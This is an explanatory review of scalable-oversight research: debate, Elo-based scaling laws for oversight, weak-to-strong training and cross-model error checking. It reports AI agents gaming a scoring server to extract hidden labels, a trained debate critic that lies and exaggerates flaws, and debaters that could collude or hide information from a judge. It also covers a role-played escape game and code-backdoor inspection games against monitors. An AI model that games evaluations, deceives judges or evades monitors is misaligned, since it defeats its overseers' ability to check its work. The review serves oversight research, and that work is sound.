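In a blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only the solver's first answer when they use the trained model. The critic can therefore lie as long as it pushes the solver towards correct work. They were still discouraged that it used bold text and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and that models that are already misaligned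 could cooperate to fool the judge.

A second round of argument did help when the judge was weaker. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve the problems itself. Letting the solver reply to the criticism brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a single criticism. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training than they did when Elasky and colleagues used debate only to judge finished answers.

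In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues found a gap like the one Saunders and colleagues found between discrimination and critique. They trained the critic directly on the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from.

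### Persuasive style and selected facts

Human judges also have weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story they had not read. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or return to facts introduced at the start. They did this equally for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect.

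The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not that side was right. No single technique had a significant effect. The effect may be smaller for ordinary persuasive writing, because the researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but there were only four stories, and that side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. The two stories in which it spoke first may have been easier to solve.

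The debaters had instructions not to invent facts, and each opened with true facts that favoured its side. An opponent can supply what a debater leaves out, but has a reason to do so only if it bears on the question in dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove the bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict, but may also form a view about who is to blame, a question nobody has debated.

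The analysis is mathematical and involves no experiment. A debater reports a probability at each step of a long calculation, and its opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. The debater shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on the answer to some other question. If each shift is small enough, the opponent has no grounds for a challenge, and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. Yet the record's information about the other question grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, up to a limit, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps. If the shifts are half as large, the debater needs four times as many steps to convey the same amount of information.

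The proof concerns how much the record reveals, and does not show that a judge would believe something false. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over many steps. The smallest shift the opponent can catch then shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so averaging over 100 steps exposes shifts about a tenth as large. Checking such a challenge takes the judge more work, and the remedy covers only persistent shifts in one direction. It does not stop a debater from choosing which true facts about a bridge to present.

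## A formula for oversight success based on game ratings

Most experiments on debate and critique test a few pairings of an evaluator with a model. They show whether assistance helped in those pairings, but not whether it will help when the next model is stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) proposed a formula to predict this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which one model oversees another, rated the models on their results, and fitted lines showing how the ratings rise with general ability. They then used these lines to estimate how often a weaker model would successfully oversee a much stronger one.

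### From game results to ratings

In each game, the overseen model, which Engels and colleagues call Houdini, tries to get away with something, and the overseer, called the Guard, tries to prevent it. Up to 14 models took part, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to ChatGPT-4o. Each played both roles against the others, which gave win rates for every pairing.

The researchers converted this table into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. Each model has one rating for its play as an overseer, *G*, and another for its play as an overseen model, *H*. The researchers chose the ratings so that the following formula reproduced the win rates as closely as possible:

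probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the overseer wins half the games. Every 400 points of difference changes the odds by a factor of ten. If the overseen model is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the overseer wins one game in 11, or about 9%. An overseer rated 200 points below the model wins 24% of games, and one rated 400 points above it wins 91%.

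A single rating for each role hides how performance varies by opponent. An overseer might be unusually good at catching one opponent and unusually bad at catching a copy of itself, and its rating would average over both.

### From general ability to game rating

Engels and colleagues next asked how a model's rating in a game depends on its general ability. They expected three stages. At first, extra ability makes no difference, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Beyond some threshold, extra ability raises the rating. In a simple game such as tic-tac-toe, it stops doing so once both players play perfectly.

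They describe this with a line that is flat at both ends. If *x* is general ability, the game rating is:

- *R*₁ when *x* is below a lower threshold *x*₁
- *R*₁ + *m*(*x* − *x*₁) between the two thresholds
- *R*₂ when *x* is above an upper threshold *x*₂

The slope *m* is the number of game rating points a model gains for each point of general ability. With a slope of 2, for example, a model 100 points above the lower threshold has a game rating 200 points above the bottom level. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the straight middle section is a simplification.

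For general ability they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which comes from users' votes.

The researchers first tried the idea on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11 and 16. From 16, the opponent can't reach 21 but has to move to a number from which the first player can. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the researchers ran the programs against each other. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose among mid-strength models, and levelled off among models whose programs used the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the pattern well.

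Not every oversight game showed all three stages. For each game, the researchers chose between a straight line and one with a flat end, using a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

### The slopes in four games

In the party game Mafia, the overseen model plays one mafioso hidden among five villagers, and the overseer plays the villagers. The mafioso secretly removes one player each night. Each day, all the players talk and then vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win by removing the mafioso, who wins by surviving until the villagers no longer outnumber him. Stronger models played both roles better, but extra ability helped detection more than deception.

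In Debate, the overseen model argues both sides and "wins" when the overseer, acting as judge, picks the wrong one. The main results are from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters did about as well as weaker ones, as one would expect if extra skill helps the true and false sides equally. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic exercises. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, however, stronger judges hardly did better than weaker ones.

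In the code-inspection game, the overseen model hides a fault in a program and the overseer looks for it. The overseen models' ratings rose steeply with model strength while the overseers' barely changed, although the overseers began with a large advantage. Stronger overseen models more often produced altered programs that still worked, but they were no better at hiding the faults. Their working programs were no more likely to get past inspection than those of weaker models.

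In the last game, the overseen model plays an AI trying to escape a company's control, the overseer plays the system that monitors it, and a third model narrates events and decides the outcome. Stronger overseers did better, while the strength of the overseen model mostly made little difference. The narrator may have influenced the results, since it brought the same fictional scientist into 12% of the games as someone for the AI to manipulate.

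### Why the relative slopes matter

Suppose each new overseer faces a model 200 points ahead of it in general ability. As both improve, oversight gets easier or harder depending on which role gains more game points from extra ability. The table assumes that an overseer at the starting level is evenly matched with an overseen model of the same general ability.

| Overseer's general ability | Overseer slope 1, overseen slope 0.5 | Overseer slope 0.5, overseen slope 1 |
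|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 36% | 24% |
| 400 points higher | 64% | 9% |

The overseen model stays 200 points ahead in both columns. In the left-hand column, the overseer gains 400 game points and its opponent only 200, so the overseer's chance of winning rises. In the right-hand column, the gains are reversed, and the overseer's chance falls.

Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight tasks with a steep line for overseers, a shallow one for overseen models, and an initial advantage for the overseers. This assumes that overseers improve along with the models they oversee, but people are unlikely to improve at that pace. If the overseer in the table stays at the starting level while the model's lead grows from 200 points to 600, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 36% to 15% even in the favourable game, and from 24% to 3% in the unfavourable one. For a human overseer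 with fixed abilities, only the slope of the overseen models' line matters, and the best result to hope for is a flat line.

Estimated oversight success depends on the level of the lines as well as their slope. The escape game has much the same pattern of slopes as Debate, but Engels and colleagues estimate far lower oversight success for the escape game.

### Nested oversight

An overseer much weaker than its target might still succeed by working through intermediaries. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on until the chain reaches the target. Leike's plan for aligning stronger systems is similar.

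Let *g* be the general gap, meaning how far the target is ahead of the starting overseer in general ability, and let *n* be the number of steps. Each step then covers *g*/*n* points. The domain gap, *d*, is the target's rating in the game minus the starting overseer's rating. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

*P*(*n*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

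where each *p* comes from the Elo formula.

When both lines have a slope of 1, every step has the same chance of success. Climbing one step raises both players' ratings equally, so the difference between them stays at *d* − *g* + *g*/*n*. The product becomes

*P*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((*d* − *g* + *g*/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*).

With a general gap of 400 and a domain gap of 0, the target is much more capable overall, but its rating in this game equals the starting overseer's. With one step, the overseer and target are evenly matched, so oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each overseer has a lead of 200 points and wins 76.0% of the time, so both steps succeed 57.7% of the time. With three steps, the lead is 267 points and each step succeeds 82.3% of the time, but all three succeed only 55.7% of the time.

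Adding a step therefore gives each overseer an easier opponent, but it also gives the chain one more chance to fail. In this example, an overseer has a 400-point lead over an overseen model of the same general ability. Even infinitely small steps would therefore each fail 9% of the time, and a long enough chain would almost certainly fail.

Intermediaries help only if overseers have an advantage over their equals. In the next table, the domain gap varies, which changes that advantage, while the general gap stays at 400 and both slopes stay at 1.

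| Steps | No advantage over equals (*d* = 400) | 400-point advantage (*d* = 0) | 800-point advantage (*d* = −400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in the first column, however large the gap. They show that when the overseers' advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches *g* × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of general ability. In the table, choosing the best number of steps adds only 8 points in the middle column and 3 in the last, far less than moving from one column to the next.

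The researchers found that a larger general gap makes oversight easier if the domain gap is fixed, which sounds paradoxical. With a domain gap of 0, raising the general gap from 400 to 1,000 raises the best success rate from 58% to about 95%. But fixing the domain gap means that the target is no better at this game despite being far more capable, so models at the starting overseer's own level must be very bad at it. In practice, a more capable target usually has a higher game rating too. When the researchers followed their fitted lines, success generally fell as the gap grew.

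They considered only equal steps, so a chain with uneven ones might do better.

### Estimates at a 400-point gap

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Overseen models' ratings as ability rises | Overseers' ratings as ability rises | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
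| Mafia | Rise | Rise faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Roughly flat | Rise | 51.7% |
| Code inspection | Rise steeply | Nearly flat | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | Mostly flat | Rise | 9.4% |

The estimates are for a 400-point gap in general ability. The resulting gap in game rating depends on the lines relating general ability to game rating. When the slopes of these lines differ, the estimate also depends on how capable the starting overseer is. The lowest two estimates happen to be close to the 9% that follows from a 400-point deficit in game rating.

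Engels and colleagues hope that researchers could one day use similar calculations, with more realistic tasks, to estimate the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. For comparison, they cite a US limit for nuclear reactors of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. If an oversight attempt fails with probability *p*, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after *k* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Even if *p* is 10%, this chance drops below half by the seventh attempt. The failure rates in the table are between 48% and 91%.

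### Guessing does as well

Debate's 51.7% is less encouraging than it looks next to the other numbers. A judge choosing between a right and a wrong answer would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, so 51.7% corresponds to a discrimination of 3.4 percentage points, where 100 would be perfect.

If the line for debaters is exactly flat, the first judge faces the same odds against every debater, however capable, so intermediate steps can't make her task easier. The best chain then has a single step, and its success rate is the starting judge's accuracy, whatever the gap. This is an approximation, because the fitted slope is only near zero. Still, the 51.7% figure seems mainly to reflect a judge who can hardly tell which side is right, and is weak evidence of how well debate works for oversight across a gap of 400 points.

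Engels and colleagues mention the coin toss, and say that random players almost never win the other three games. For Mafia, this conflicts with the arithmetic. Suppose the game begins at night, every vote removes someone, and all the villagers vote for the same randomly chosen player. Five players remain after the first night, so the first vote catches the mafioso one time in five. If it misses, three players remain after the second night, and the next vote catches him one time in three. The villagers therefore win 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3, or 47%, of games. If the game begins with a vote instead, they win 37.5%.

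Villagers who ignored the discussion and chose whom to eliminate at random would do far better than the estimated 13.5%, because a mafioso cannot influence a random draw. Weak villagers may do worse than chance because they listen to a persuasive liar. A line fitted to Elo ratings can predict success rates below the level of guessing, but an overseer who knows she is outmatched can choose to guess. Guessing is little help for oversight, however, since it would also condemn many innocent models.

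### Lines extended beyond the data

The models in the experiment had Chatbot Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377. Even if the weakest were the starting overseer, a target 400 points ahead would be rated 1503, well above any model tested. All four estimates therefore depend on extending the lines beyond the tested range. The calculation also assumes that the lines never flatten, although in the theory they flatten at the ends.

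The code-inspection line gives a specific reason to doubt the 10.0% figure. Stronger models did better there because more of their altered programs worked, and that share can't exceed 100%. Once nearly all of the programs work, the line should flatten unless models also learn to hide faults better. If it flattens, 10.0% could be too low. The figure could be too high if overseers stop improving first, or if stronger models do learn to hide faults better.

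The experiment's strongest model, ChatGPT-4o, is far less capable than the models available in late 2026. Refitting the lines with current models would show directly whether they stay straight, but no one appears to have done this.

Studies of other games suggest that a model's rating does not always follow its general ability. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on 18 competitive games, then recalculated the ratings for each type of game. In games where players choose from a table of payoffs, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came second and the 12-billion-parameter version came last, 166 points behind. In negotiation, nine of the ten models were within 27 points of each other, too close to tell any two apart.

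Ratings also spread out more in longer games. Their standard deviation was 26 points for single-round games, 53 for games with a fixed number of rounds, and 89 for open-ended games. A longer game can therefore make the same models look further apart, so a difference in slope between Debate and Mafia may partly reflect how long the players interact.

### Adversaries following instructions

Engels and colleagues told the overseen models to deceive or escape. Training them to do so might have produced more capable opponents, but many of the models were proprietary, so the researchers could not retrain them. They acknowledge that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. The escape test is also limited because the models only planned an escape in a story and did not carry one out.

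The wording of the instructions can change which model looks most deceptive. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), which tested models on a small version of Mafia, measured their skill at deception again after replacing the prompts entirely. The correlation between the old and new scores was only about 0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.2. Smaller changes to the prompts would probably matter less, but when a line is fitted to 14 models, a change in a few of their scores can change its slope.

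Other studies fit poorly with the finding that greater ability improves detection more than it improves deception. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao and Vats, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. An automated detector identified the mafia less accurately in the GPT-4o games, which Kao and Vats take as a sign that the model deceives better than people do. The detector may also have done worse because copies of one model sound alike and are hard to tell apart. *WOLF* (2025) reviews several earlier studies in which models lied convincingly but were poor at noticing lies.

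These results don't directly contradict the slopes, because a model can be better at lying than at detecting lies and still gain more in detection for each further point of ability. Kao and Vats also tested only one model, so they could not measure a slope. But win rates alone don't show that anyone was caught lying, since villagers can also win by luck. *WOLF* criticises earlier work for recording who won but not which statements were lies or which lies the other players caught.

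### No human overseers

Every overseer in the experiment was a language model, so human ratings on these scales are unknown. Without them, the formula can't predict when models will become too capable for people to evaluate. People would have to supply or approve the first overseer in any chain, because no earlier model could check it.

People can take part in such tests, as they did in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues. Every judge faced the same debater, so the capability gap varied only with the judge, and the judges' accuracy before the debate gives a measure of that gap. Researchers could fit a line to such measurements for both people and models, without assuming that a general rating describes someone's ability on a particular topic.

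A different measure of the gap may also be better than the one Engels and colleagues used. The gains in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* depended on whether the critic could judge answers better than the judge could, and a formula based only on general ability would leave this out.

### Steps that may not be independent

The product formula assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 76% of the time, so multiplying gives 57.7% for the chain. The chain would succeed 76% of the time if the steps always succeeded or failed together, and only 52% of the time if they never failed together. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, so their games cannot show which of these limits the true rate is closer to.

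They also did not test what happens to a model after an overseer beats it. An overseer wins by identifying a mafioso, finding a fault or preventing an escape, in each case against a model instructed to misbehave. The next step of the chain requires that same model to be a trustworthy overseer. Being caught does not make it trustworthy, and none of the four games includes retraining that might.

### Human votes as the measure of ability

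Engels and colleagues wanted to know how oversight changes as models become more capable, but the horizontal axis of their fitted lines measures capability by people's votes on Chatbot Arena. This reliance on human judgment is a central difficulty in the subject. Engels and colleagues accept that the ratings are imperfect, and suggest that people's preferences may explain why some weaker models did not fit the line in the counting game.

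The Elo formula shows how such votes can hide a capability gap. Suppose one model's answer is always better than another's, but voters choose it only 60% of the time. The ratings will then differ by 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. If voters can't see any difference, the ratings will be equal, however large the gap in correctness.

This would distort the estimates most at the top of the scale. If voters notice only half of each improvement among the strongest models, ratings there rise only half as much, and a 400-point gap represents twice as much real improvement as it does among weaker models. A line fitted to the weaker models would be too shallow for the stronger ones. Scores on tasks whose answers a program can check would avoid this problem but would cover fewer abilities.

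### Theoretical responses in 2026

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) objects that Engels and colleagues measured how oversight success varies with the capability gap but had no general theory of how to allocate oversight. It proposes a criterion for recognising when an oversight process is hiding an AI agent's true competence. The objection does not show that the fitted lines are wrong.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) is more directly relevant to extending the lines. It studies how much effort it takes to keep a model's failures below a fixed level as the model grows, and lists Engels and colleagues' work among the closest earlier measurements. If the total effort is a sum of several power laws, each for a different kind of failure, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates, so measurements on small models underestimate how fast the total will grow.

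Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to ratings, so the theorem does not apply to their work. The same algebra would apply, though, if an overseen model could win in several ways and its total odds of winning were the sum of the odds for each. Suppose that at equal general ability, a common method gives the model odds of 1 to 1 and a rare method gives it odds of 1 to 100. Suppose also that the common method's odds grow tenfold for every 1,600 points of general advantage, while the rare method's odds grow tenfold for every 400 points.

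A line fitted through the odds at gaps of 0 and 274 points, the range the experiment covered, predicts that the overseer would still win 8% of the time at a gap of 1,600 points. The true figure in this example is 0.9%, because the rare method has become the usual one. The prediction is almost exactly right at a gap of 400 points, so a test there would not have revealed the problem.

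## How weak supervision and answer checking change as the gap widens

The game ratings estimate how often a weaker overseer would beat a stronger model. A weaker overseer can also supply training labels, and a stronger model trained on them may become more accurate than the overseer. Researchers have measured how much of this improvement remains as the capability gap grows. They have also measured whether a model detects more of another model's mistakes as its lead over that model grows.

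### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of a human supervisor. Their procedure at OpenAI had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
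3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where the result is the student's accuracy after step 2. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

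A score above 0 is possible because the large model already learned a lot about the task in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do. If the model copied its supervisor perfectly, it would copy the mistakes too and score 0. Burns and colleagues say this should happen with unlimited weak labels.

PGR can fall while the student improves. Suppose a larger student reaches 75% under the same supervisor, but its ceiling is 90%. Its PGR is then 0.5, lower than before, because more of its ability goes unused. Researchers also need correct labels to find the ceiling, so they cannot calculate PGR for tasks nobody can mark.

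### The first results

OpenAI's models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, so the largest used about ten million times as much as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | As the student grew |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (median) | Above 20% across the widest gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across some small gaps | Fell |
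| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Stayed low |

Even within one family of models, the effect of a wider gap depended on the task. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to ordinary RLHF, and it had the worst results.

How well the remedies worked also depended on the gap. One remedy added a training term that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. Another remedy trained a chain of models, each on labels from the one before. This helped in chess, helped a little on language tasks and did nothing for reward modelling. Chess was the only task on which PGR fell as the gap widened,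 so splitting the gap into smaller steps had the most room to help there.

When the gap was wide, students often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 points of PGR in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. Burns and colleagues found that point by checking against correct labels, which a developer relying on weak supervision would not have.

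They gave two reasons why weak models may be poor stand-ins for people. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, so they may copy human errors more readily than a large model copies a small model's. In these experiments, though, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

The second reason is that the strong models had probably seen people do similar tasks in their pretraining data. On many tasks, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so they may have needed very little teaching. Knowledge that no one has written down could be harder to draw out. Both differences would make the measured PGR too optimistic. Burns and colleagues suggested testing for this by having eight- and nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

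### Newer models

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) repeated the basic experiment with two families of open models. The teacher was the smallest model in each family, with 1 billion parameters for OLMo2 and 0.6 billion for Qwen3. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The paper measures recovery from the student's score before training. The last column instead applies OpenAI's formula to the same results.

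| Student | Before training | Weak labels | Correct labels | Recovery from student's start | Recovery from teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 91% | 91% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 48% | 85% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 12% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 76% | 93% |
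| Qwen3, 8 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 82% | 96% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 87% | 97% |

The largest OLMo2 model scores 83% on OpenAI's formula, which measures whether a student beats its supervisor. But the model was already so far ahead of its supervisor that it would have scored 81% without the supervisor's training. The other formula measures whether the supervision helped by comparing the model with its own starting point. By that measure, it gained 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points.

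OpenAI's trends held only in part. On these questions, recovery fell with student size in OLMo2 and changed little in Qwen3. In chess, the three OLMo2 students recovered 67%, 35% and 38% by OpenAI's formula, which roughly matches the earlier decline. Recovery varied among the Qwen3 students, but the largest student recovered about 95%. These experiments cover a much narrower range than OpenAI's, since no student had more than about 23 times as many parameters as its teacher.

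Uzunoğlu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity which of its labels were right. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model only on the labels this network rated most likely to be right, its recovery by their formula rose from 12% to 96%. The network had to learn from correct labels on a related set of questions, so the method still needs a reliable evaluator for those questions.

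In chess, they combined this filter with a chain of increasingly large Qwen3 models. The final student solved 48.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 44.1% after a single step and 40.0% after training on the official solutions. So a student can exceed the "ceiling", which is only the result of one way of training on correct labels. Most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter selected.

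Another way to widen the gap is to keep the supervisor fixed and use successively later versions of the same student. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for reward modelling, with 471 saved versions of two models of about 7 billion parameters. Early versions failed to beat their 1-billion-parameter supervisors. Later versions beat them, but then accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues attribute the plateau to errors in the weak labels. Accuracy alone can't confirm that, because a student trained on correct labels might have levelled off too.

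*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models were closer in size, for example when both had 7 billion parameters than when one had 1.5 billion and the other 7 billion. It also reports that stronger students gained more. Making the student larger under a fixed supervisor therefore has two opposing effects, which may be why trends differ between experiments.

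If people can label only the easy questions, the gap that matters is the difference in difficulty between those questions and the test questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training on easy questions helped less as the test questions got harder.

### What the size of the gap leaves out

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can improve a student by very different amounts. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that scores 60% can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that scores 70%. It proposes that the two have different knowledge, so the student adds the teacher's knowledge to its own. A teacher whose knowledge duplicated the student's would help less.

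The kind of error supervisors make also affects how well the student learns. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The error is lower when the supervisors' largest errors follow a pattern the student cannot represent, because the student then cannot learn them.

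More weak labels do not always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments with language models in which adding labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the gap was large. A study that varies the gap but keeps the number of labels fixed may therefore measure a mixture of the two effects.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can be confidently wrong in the cases its supervisor understands least. Performance gap recovered (PGR) gives these errors the same weight as any others.

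### AI agents working on the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had raised PGR further than its researchers had. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked with a shared forum and a server that returned the PGR of any set of predictions. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat answers people preferred. Two researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

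Several of the agents' methods used what the student had already learned to decide which labels to trust. One method, which scored 0.75, kept a label only if it fit how the student already grouped similar examples.

The agents also cheated. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit, and compare the scores, which revealed the correct label for that question. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs instead of using the teacher or the student. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Even without cheating, unlimited submissions let the agents pick whatever happened to suit the test questions, so 0.97 is probably a little high.

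Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the best human-tuned score. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic thinks its simple scoring method may be the reason.

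The human baseline of 0.23 fits OpenAI's finding that preference data is a hard case. The agents showed that better methods exist for one pair of models. They did not vary the gap, so their results don't show whether those methods would still work with a wider gap.

### One model checking another

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, studied how well one model can detect another's errors without correct answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Gorbett and Jana had a second model, the checker, read the first model's answer, and they recorded the probability it gave to each token. Their score is

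exp(−average of log *p*),

where *p* is the checker's probability for a token. An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 scores 2, and one whose tokens each had 0.01 scores 100. In one example, the first model gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The checker gave "1942" a low probability, so the score was high and flagged the error.

The researchers measured detection by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They defined the capability gap as the checker's accuracy on the questions minus the first model's.

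| Questions | Correlation between gap and detection | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | +0.12 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (open trivia questions) | +0.63 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.22 | 0.43 |

Only the TriviaQA correlation is statistically significant. There, detection averaged 0.78 for pairs with large gaps and 0.59 for pairs with small ones.

A stronger checker should help when errors come from missing knowledge. Suppose a model does not know who wrote an obscure novel and names a plausible author. A checker of the same size has probably not learned the fact either, so it has no reason to give the wrong name a low probability. A stronger checker may know the real author and therefore rate the wrong name as unlikely.

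Gorbett and Jana think that differences between model families matter more on MMLU than the size of the gap, because models from different families tend to get different questions wrong. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model detected the errors of an OLMo model of the same size with an AUROC of 0.90, although the gap was only 15 points. Its AUROC was 0.84 on the errors of a much smaller Qwen model, where the gap was 30 points.

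In a long mathematical solution, the mistake may affect only a few tokens. On GSM8K, having the checker solve the problem and compare final answers raised the average AUROC from 0.62 to 0.90. This fits the bound on an independent judge's errors from Zhou's experiments.

The evidence for a difference between the question sets is weak. The *p*-values imply about 12 pairs each for MMLU and TriviaQA, and 15 for GSM8K. With 12 independent pairs, a correlation of +0.12 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.65. The pairs were also not independent, because they all came from the same seven models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. The range is too wide to support Gorbett and Jana's conclusion that a checker of equal size is as effective as a stronger one on MMLU.

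The study also included no checkers weaker than the models they checked, which is the case that worries people who work on oversight. The closest case was a TriviaQA pair with a gap of one point, where the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. The TriviaQA trend suggests that weaker checkers would struggle where they lack knowledge, but finding out how quickly they fail would require testing them.

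### When a trend becomes a scaling relation

A scaling relation has to predict results at untested sizes, and the OLMo2 results show how easily a trend can be mistaken for one. Recovery, measured from the student's own starting point, was 91%, 48% and 12% at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. These points fall nearly on a straight line, which predicts about 5% at 14 billion and reaches zero at about 15 billion. The Qwen3 student with 14 billion parameters recovered 87%. The line may still hold for OLMo2, but the number of parameters alone is not enough to predict recovery.

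Three models are too few to tell whether a trend is linear or curved, and even a study with many measurements can cover only a few models. Yao and colleagues tested 471 saved versions, but these came from only two pretraining runs. Researchers need several model families, with several sizes in each, to separate the effect of the gap from the peculiarities of one family.

They also need a wide range of gaps and a consistent way to measure them. OpenAI's experiments covered by far the widest range, measured in compute. Gorbett and Jana measured the gap in accuracy, but that gap stops growing once the stronger model answers nearly everything correctly, even if the model keeps getting more capable.

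The decisive test is to fit the relation to some models, record a prediction for models outside that range, and then check it. Burns and colleagues held out their largest model and about half the language tasks while developing their methods, which helps guard against methods that work only on familiar cases. But they did not fit a formula to their trends, and listed extrapolation across many orders of magnitude as an open question. The Elo-based fit provides a formula, but its estimates for a 400-point gap lie outside its data and remain untested.

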